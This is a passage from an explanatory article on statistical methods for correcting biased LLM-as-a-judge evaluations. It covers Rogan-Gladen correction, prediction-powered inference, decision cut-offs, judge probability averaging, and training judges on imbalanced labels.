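The measured rate can also fall when the true rate hasn't changed. If retraining leaves the unsafe rate at 10% but makes the unsafe responses subtler, the judge's recall might drop from 25% to 10%. The measured rate would then fall from 6.1% to 4.6%, a larger apparent improvement than the real halving produced.

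Judges' reported rates can differ widely in practice. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings that people with experience in the occupation gave to AI responses to workplace tasks. A score of 7 or more out of 9 meant the response was acceptable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3.0% and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 97.9%.

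Llama was close to a constant judge, since it gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs of responses that workers had scored differently. Opus separated responses somewhat, but it scored 86% of them lower than the worker did, so with the cut-off at 7 its default label was "not acceptable". A judge can also default to one label when its average score is nearly correct. GPT-OSS-120B's mean score was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the responses because its scores clustered near the cut-off.

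Lyu and Thompson also found that most responses were acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations by the workers' ratings, but in 0.3% by Opus's. GPT-OSS disagreed with the workers on 30.9% of the occupations, hardly better than the 31.3% for a rule that calls every occupation acceptable. Each response had only one worker's rating, so the results for single occupations are noisy. That noise can't explain the judges' range from 3.0% to 97.9%, because the judges scored the same responses.

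### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's recalls are known, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true rate:

estimated true rate = (measured rate + *t* − 1) / J.

For the feedback judge's 87.6%, this gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 60%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval.

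In practice, researchers have to estimate the recalls from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Let *q* be the measured rate on *n* other outputs, and let the calibration sample contain *m*₁ valid and *m*₀ invalid outputs. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *g*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ) / J,

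and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly for small samples and cut the interval off at 0 and 1. Judge labels are cheap, so *n* can be very large and the first term nearly disappears. The other two terms shrink only if people label more outputs.

In simulations of a judge with recalls of 90% and 70% and 200 calibration items, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except when the true rate was near the one value where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

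The best mix of valid and invalid outputs in the calibration sample depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues first label ten of each, then use a formula to divide the remaining labels. The formula assumes that both recalls are close to 100%, which is never true of a judge with a strong default. For the feedback judge and a model with a true rate of 60%, it would assign about 38% of the labels to invalid outputs, while the best share is about 60%, so an even split would be better.

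The correction works even if the calibration sample and the test set have different shares of valid outputs, because the formula uses only the recalls from the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues argue that this matters because researchers often label a calibration sample once and then reuse it on new data. However, the recalls must be the same in both sets, and the example of the subtler unsafe responses shows how they can differ.

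With more than two labels, a matrix replaces the two recalls. Each column belongs to a true label and lists the shares of those items to which the judge gives each label. Multiplying this matrix by the true label shares gives the judge's label shares, so

estimated true shares = inverse of the matrix × judge's label shares.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated papers with six recommendations from "strong reject" to "strong accept" and a judge that favoured the middle categories. On average, the judge gave "weak accept" to 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced the estimate to 265. The judge gave "weak reject" to 322 papers when 300 deserved it, and the correction reduced that estimate to 280. The correction also made the standard errors for these two labels three to five times as large.

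### Why the correction fails near a constant judge

A judge that always answers "valid" has a J of 0, so the corrected rate is 0/0, which is undefined. No formula can recover the true rate from its labels, because the observed rate is 100% whatever the true rate is.

If a judge is nearly constant, the corrected rate can still be computed, but it is often useless. J is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator, and the estimate of J is itself uncertain. For example, if the judge catches 3% of invalid outputs and the calibration sample contains 40 of them, there is a 30% chance that it catches none, in which case the estimated J is zero or negative.

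The matrix fails in the same way. If the judge always gives the same label, all the matrix's columns are identical, so it has no inverse. It also has no inverse if the judge treats just two of the true labels alike. For instance, a judge that can't tell a 4 from a 5 gives no information about how many of the top scores are 4s and how many are 5s, even if it identifies every lower score correctly.

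### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge labels both that sample and all the rest. The estimate is

human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people find 78% of 200 sampled outputs valid, while the judge accepts 90.0% of the sample and 91.8% of the rest. The sample seems to contain slightly too many outputs of the kind the judge rejects, so the 78% is probably a little low. The original method sets *λ* to 1 and raises the estimate to 79.8%. A later version, PPI++, uses the *λ* that minimises the variance. For the typical feedback judge that is about 0.45, which gives 78.8%.

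A constant judge has the same rate on the sample and on the rest, so the bracket is zero and the estimate is the human rate. For a judge that assigns labels at random, J and the best *λ* are both 0 (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*), so the estimate is again the human rate. In both cases the judge adds nothing to the estimate but does little harm.

The next table compares the two methods' 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a model whose true rate is 80%. It assumes 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge labels. The human labels alone give a margin of ±5.5.

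| Judge's recalls | J | Measured rate | Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0.90 | 77.0% | ±3.4 | ±2.9 |
| 87% and 80% (Judge C) | 0.67 | 73.3% | ±7.3 | ±4.4 |
| 96% and 25% (typical feedback judge) | 0.21 | 91.8% | ±17.2 | ±5.3 |
| 98% and 10% | 0.08 | 96.4% | ±31.8 | ±5.5 |
| 99% and 3% | 0.02 | 98.6% | ±81 | ±5.5 |
| 100% and 0% (constant) | 0 | 100% | undefined | ±5.5 |

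With the feedback judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is a third as precise as using the human labels alone. PPI++ improves on the human labels alone, but only as much as adding 20 more labels would.

PPI assumes that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under study. If they aren't, a weak judge can't correct the resulting bias. Suppose the human labels come from an older model with a true rate of 60%, and the new model's true rate is 80%. The original method moves the estimate only a fraction J of the way from 60% to 80%, so the feedback judge brings it to 64.2%. A constant judge leaves it at 60%, so the researcher reports the old model's rate for the new one.

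### Comparisons with weak judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge with J above 0. In their simulations with both recalls at 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the methods could use human votes for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for the win rate had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval 0.96 wide covers almost every possible win rate. Even with PPI++, the judges seem to have saved no human labels, because the 10% came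 to only 41 to 49 votes, and by the standard formula those votes alone would give an interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide.

Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges received each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

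| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, recalls from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, recalls from each model (twice the human labels) | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |
| PPI++ with twice the human labels | 14.2 | 9.0 to 19.5 |

The uncorrected labels ranked the wrong model first because the judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Reusing Qwen's recalls for Gemma made this worse, since the correction treated the judge's bias as a real difference between the models and divided it by J. Measuring the recalls separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead, probably because the human-labelled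 third of the questions happened to favour Gemma.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report both recalls and J, with confidence intervals, for every model they compare, and make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Researchers need these checks even when a result looks plausible. On law questions, the same judge had a J below 0.2 for both models, yet the uncorrected difference was almost exactly right because the errors on the two models happened to cancel.

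Whether a judge saves human labels depends on J far more than on raw agreement. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. They calculated how many human labels the Rogan–Gladen correction would need to match the precision of labelling a random sample of answers. The judge saved labels in only six pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images.

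Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would take four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that always said "correct" would have been right nearly as often as Sonnet. By the same calculation, using the typical programming-feedback judge would take about eight times as many human labels for a model with a true rate of 80%. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, reduced the number of labels by about a third.

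Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges made the corrected estimate more precise than human labels alone. Their condition for improving precision requires each recall to be above about 85% when the two are equal. GPT-4.1-mini met this condition on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, so the correction can be worthwhile with an accurate judge.

When human labels are scarce, limiting which recalls the correction may assume can somewhat improve the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike, and by up to about 30% when items were also grouped by the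 judge's confidence. The method can't correct for a constant judge, because when a judge accepts valid and invalid outputs equally often, the true rate drops out of the part of the formula that uses the judge-only labels.

Lyu and Thompson tried prediction-powered estimates on the workplace ratings, and the median improvement in precision was zero. Their judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, which limits the possible reduction in the standard error to about 4%. After they recalibrated the judges' scores against workers' ratings, every judge's overall acceptance rate was within 0.1 points of the workers' rate. A constant fitted to the same ratings, with no judge involved, did about as well.

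## Why a judge defaults to one label, and how the judge can be changed

A judge can default to one label even when it has useful evidence about the items. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe, and the strongest warning sign the judge can detect is five times as common in unsafe responses as in safe ones. Before the judge reads a response, the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 9. The warning sign raises them to 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or 36%. "Safe" is still the more likely label, so a judge that always outputs the more likely label never outputs "unsafe".

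This rule gives the highest possible raw agreement. Suppose the sign appears in five of the 10 unsafe responses and nine of the 90 safe ones. Flagging those 14 responses would lower raw agreement from 90% to 86% but raise Youden's J from 0 to 0.40, because it would use information that a judge discards by answering "safe" every time. A response with the sign has a 36% chance of being unsafe, compared with 6% for one without it.

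### Moving the cut-off

The remedy is to flag a response whenever its probability of being unsafe exceeds a chosen cut-off. If a miss costs *m* and a false alarm costs *f*, flagging is the cheaper choice when the probability is above

*f* / (*m* + *f*).

Raw agreement weights both kinds of error equally, so the cut-off is 50%. Balanced accuracy weights each error by the inverse of its reference label's prevalence, so the cut-off is the prevalence of "unsafe", here 10%.

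A simple model shows how much the cut-off could matter for the programming-feedback judges. The model assumes that the evidence that a comment is invalid follows a bell curve for valid comments and the same curve, shifted upwards, for invalid ones. The typical judge's recalls of 96% and 25% imply that the curves' centres are 1.08 standard deviations apart. The first and last rows of the table show what the same judge would do with other cut-offs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's row uses its published recalls.

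| Cut-off | Recall of "valid" | Recall of "invalid" | Raw agreement | Youden's J | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for raw agreement | 99.8% | 4% | 92.5% | 0.03 | 59% |
| Typical feedback judge | 96% | 25% | 91% | 0.21 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 0.37 | 21% |
| Best for J | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.41 | 16% |

The cut-off that maximises raw agreement makes the judge give almost every comment the same label. Gemini caught twice as many invalid comments as the typical judge, but its recalls imply nearly the same distance, 1.07. Under this model, Gemini was no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones and only needed less evidence to reject a comment. Testing this explanation would require the judges' probabilities as well as their labels.

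Choosing a cut-off also requires human labels, because an LLM's probabilities are often badly calibrated, so 36% may not mean a 36% chance. The researcher has to choose the cut-off on one labelled sample and measure the judge on another, since a cut-off performs better on the sample it was fitted to than on new data. The feedback judges' minority veto is a cut-off of this kind, applied to the number of "invalid" votes.

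### Worked examples in the prompt

The prompt can move the cut-off by accident. Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of video answers. It outputs "Yes" or "No", whichever is more probable, and they suggest that worked examples with mostly "Yes" verdicts add a fixed bonus to "Yes". Using three "Yes" examples out of four raised the judge's acceptance rate to 86%, but the opposite mix did not lower it. The rate was 58.0% with one "Yes" example and 55.0% or 55.5% with two, all close to the human rate of 56.5%. A second dataset showed the same pattern.

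Ahmad and colleagues' explanation is that the judge already leans towards "Yes", so "No" examples must first cancel that lean. But such a judge should answer "Yes" too often when its examples are balanced, and this one didn't. The evidence is also thin, because they tested only one set of examples for each skewed mix, and the mostly-"Yes" set had a different blend of question types.

The mostly-"Yes" examples seem to have moved the judge's cut-off without making it worse at telling answers apart. In the bell-curve model, the distance between the curves is 0.84 with those examples and between 0.43 and 0.93 with the other three sets. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging results over several sets. They also point to contextual calibration, which estimates a model's bias towards particular labels from its label probabilities on an input with no content, then corrects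 for it.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how much information a judge's top label leaves out. The judges scored responses from 1 to 9. One method took the most probable score, as ordinary text output does, and the other averaged the nine scores, weighted by probability. Two responses can have the same most probable score but different averages.

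The researchers compared the methods on RewardBench and on the MT-Bench pairs where the human votes were unanimous, counting a tie as half right. Across all judges and settings, the average did better in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each response separately, with and without an instruction to explain its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

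| Judge | Top score, with reasoning | Average, with reasoning | Top score, no reasoning | Average, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, Llama's top scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the average picked the better response in 69% of those. Breaking these ties accounts for 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 points, of its 7.1-point gain.

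When a judge gives mostly high scores, the small probabilities it assigns to low scores can also be informative. One of the other methods lowers a response's score if the judge assigns even a 1% probability to a low score. On MT-Bench without reasoning, this raised Llama's accuracy from 71.9% to 79.2%, although the plain average did better, at 81.5%.

Reasoning narrowed the judges' probabilities. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's score for a RewardBench response averaged about 0.8 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that following one line of reasoning removes the judge's initial uncertainty. When judges gave scores and the researchers took the average, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. But small judges often needed reasoning to choose directly between two responses. When Prometheus made these choices using the average, leaving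 out the reasoning reduced its accuracy on MT-Bench from 75.4% to 33.4%.

A judge can be certain of different scores for different responses, so a narrow spread for one response isn't over-centralisation. But the narrow spread removes information that a better cut-off could have used.

Using probabilities also helps when a judge favours responses in one position. If the judge gives a separate verdict for each response order, conflicting verdicts become a tie. Combining the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% in a version with three options and reasoning.

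Averaging is most useful for comparing two responses, because a judge's general tendency to give high scores affects both and largely cancels out. A judge that labels single responses "safe" or "unsafe" still needs a cut-off.

### Instructions that create a default to "tie"

Instructions meant to remove one bias can make a judge default to one label. Zhao and colleagues gave judges five increasingly strict instructions about citations. The main test used 100 pairs of responses that gave the same correct answer. One response in each pair had a complete chain of evidence, and the other had citations but was missing a step. People preferred the complete response in 91 pairs and called the other nine ties. The table shows how often each judge answered "tie" across both response orders.

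| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Choose the better response | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1. Don't prefer a response merely because it looks cited | 0% | 2.5% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2. Ignore citation format, length and polish | 1% | 9% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 3. Judge correctness first, then use support or specificity to break ties | 1% | 28.5% | 21% | 8% | 57% |
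| 4. Call a tie if both give the same correct answer | 98% | 89% | 85% | 74.5% | 48% |

Nearly all the new ties replaced correct choices. GPT-5.5 picked the better response 99% of the time under instruction 3 and 2% under instruction 4.

The last row mostly shows that the judges followed instruction 4, which was to ignore differences in support. The result for instruction 3 is more revealing because that instruction allows better support to break a tie, yet Claude called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs. People agreed with only about 12% of those ties, hardly more than the 9% expected if Claude had picked the pairs at random.

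Strict instructions did solve the original problem. On pairs with identical content, GPT-5.5 had preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time, and a strict instruction correctly turned all of those verdicts into ties. But a judge that always answered "tie" would also reach 100% agreement on such pairs, so a developer who tested only on them couldn't tell whether the instruction had fixed the judge or made it default to "tie".

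Instruction 1, the mildest warning, may be the best compromise. On 100 other pairs, with differences so small that people usually called them ties, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse, cited response 50.5% of the time without the warning. Instruction 1 lowered this to zero without worsening GPT-5.5's results on the main test. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well it works on the pairs with identical content.

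They also tried splitting the task in two. The judge first converts both responses into a fixed form that lists the answer, the supporting facts and any missing support, but leaves out citations. It then compares the forms. With this procedure, the judges chose the better response 96.5% to 100% of the time, but it costs five to six times as much as a single judgement. The form also covers the same defect that the researchers had put into the weaker responses, so the high scores may not carry over to other defects.

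### Alignment training and crowded scores

Developers train most LLMs to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, a process called alignment. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training makes judges overuse certain scores. The researchers compared four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after alignment. The models rated translations, grammar corrections and word difficulty from 0 to 9, and the researchers averaged ten scores per item.

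They measured crowding by kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit close together and a few lie far away. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0 on their scale. The effect was largest for translations from English to German, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48:

| Model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation with people before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
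| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(One of the paper's tables gives 21.05 for Qwen2 after alignment, apparently copied from Llama's row. The others give 4.21.)

After alignment, the models' translation scores clustered around 8, even though human scores differed between languages. But the wider results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections, but in only 15 of 28 on translations. The aligned models also usually judged better, correlating more strongly with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons. All four exceptions came from Gemma.

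Sato and colleagues suggest using kurtosis to choose a judge when there are no human scores, because models with higher kurtosis tended to have lower correlations. This is risky because a judge that divides its scores evenly between 7 and 8 has the lowest possible kurtosis, −2, and a constant judge's kurtosis is undefined. A good judge can also have a high kurtosis if nearly all the items deserve the same score.

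The researchers tried to correct the aligned models in three ways:

- Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, reduced crowding but didn't necessarily improve the correlation with people.
- Calibration gave less weight to scores that the judge used more often than people did. On the German translations it raised Llama's correlation from 0.35 to 0.38 but lowered Mistral's from 0.20 to 0.15. It can't help when all ten scores for an item are the same, because their weighted average is still that score.
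- Changing the scale worked best, but the best scale depended on the model and task. On English grammar corrections, a scale from 1 to 5 raised Mistral's correlation from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowered Qwen2's from 0.37 to 0.35.

Aligned models differ in how tightly they cluster their scores. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judges for research-level mathematics, two Qwen3 models gave scores close to 10 out of 10, while two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. A wider spread doesn't necessarily make a judge's scores more like human ones. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared 42 judges with people on two Indian benchmarks and found that training spread out the judges' scores without bringing them closer to the pattern of the human scores.

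### Training a judge on unbalanced verdicts

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the reference label and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward therefore equals raw agreement on the training set. When the judge can't tell items apart, choosing the most common label gives the highest average reward, so training pushes the judge towards that label.

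A judge that has nearly collapsed onto one label also has trouble recovering. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the judge assess each item several times and reinforces the verdicts that earn more than the group's average. If all the verdicts are the same, none earns more than the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. With four attempts per item, a judge that answers "incorrect" 5% of the time gives four "correct" verdicts on 81% of items.

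In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) encountered both problems while training judges to check single steps in mathematical solutions. To label a step automatically, they had a model finish the solution 16 times from that point and counted how often it reached the right answer. They tried three rules for turning these counts into labels. For the smaller of their two models, one rule labelled 70.2% of steps correct and another 56.5%. They then discarded steps with the more common label until the two labels were equally frequent.

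They tested this balancing on a larger judge, with 7 billion parameters, using the benchmark ProcessBench. The judge had to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there was none. The table shows its average accuracy over the benchmark's four sets of problems.

| Labelling rule | Training labels | Accuracy on solutions with an error | Accuracy on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
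| Success still possible after the step | balanced | 55% | 53% |
| | unbalanced | 28% | 69% |
| Success rate compared with the previous step | balanced | 59% | 63% |
| | unbalanced | 36% | 73% |
| Success rate and progress combined | balanced | 64% | 60% |
| | unbalanced | 38% | 70% |

Without balancing, the judges strongly favoured "correct" but didn't always choose it. Balancing raised their scores by 23 to 27 points on solutions with an error and lowered them by 10 to 16 points on correct ones. The gain is larger than the loss, so balancing probably did more than move the cut-off for "correct".

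Reasoning helped here, unlike in most of Wang and colleagues' scoring tests. When Xiong and colleagues trained a judge with the second labelling rule to answer without reasoning, its accuracy on solutions with an error fell from 59% to 40%, while its accuracy on correct ones barely changed. This is probably because finding a mathematical mistake requires working through the step. Collapse can also happen without reinforcement learning. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), on a recommendation system, describes judges that favoured the majority label after fine-tuning on unbalanced examples. The system's developers also rebalanced the data to address this.

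The clearest evidence that the mix of training labels can create a default comes from a legal classifier, not a judge of AI outputs. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to predict which of four decisions Chinese prosecutors had made. They varied only the share of each decision among the 2,000 training cases. When 55% of the training cases were ones prosecutors had dropped for insufficient evidence, the model's recall for that decision rose from 24% before training to 91%, but its precision fell from 64% to 8%. These figures imply that the model predicted the decision about 30 times as often as before training, but correctly identified fewer than four times as many cases.

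Balanced training avoided such an extreme default, but macro-F1 rose only from 0.45 to 0.46 and raw agreement fell from 86% to 81%. Lu and colleagues argue that rewarding only the right label doesn't teach the model the legal distinctions, and that rewarding its reasoning might.

Developers who don't want to discard data could instead give a larger reward for a correct verdict on a rare label, which would make the average reward proportional to balanced accuracy. This has no effect with standard GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. All the verdicts in a group concern the same item, so the weight cancels. Developers using standard GRPO have to weight the item's contribution to the update instead, or show the judge rare items more often. None of the training studies described here tests weighted rewards.

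### When the penalised score becomes the target

A developer who optimises balanced accuracy or J can end up with a judge that flags too much. In the bell-curve model, the cut-off with the highest J rejects a third of all programming comments, and only 16% of those rejections are correct. If 1% of the comments were invalid, that share would drop to 2.4%, but balanced accuracy would not change.

Testing many prompts on the same few rare items can also make the chosen prompt look better than it is. Suppose a developer has 20 prompts that each catch half of all unsafe responses, and tests them on a set with ten unsafe responses. If the results are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one prompt catches eight or more. The developer would probably choose that prompt and report a recall of 80% or higher, although its true recall is 50%. A fresh labelled sample would usually expose the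 mistake.

To avoid over-flagging, a developer can set a limit on false alarms and choose the cut-off with the highest recall within it. The right cut-off depends on what happens to the flagged items. The typical feedback judge rejects about 6% of comments, which suits a team that can recheck only that many, even though the judge misses three-quarters of the invalid ones. A team that can recheck a third of the comments could use the cut-off with the highest J and catch 70% of the invalid ones.
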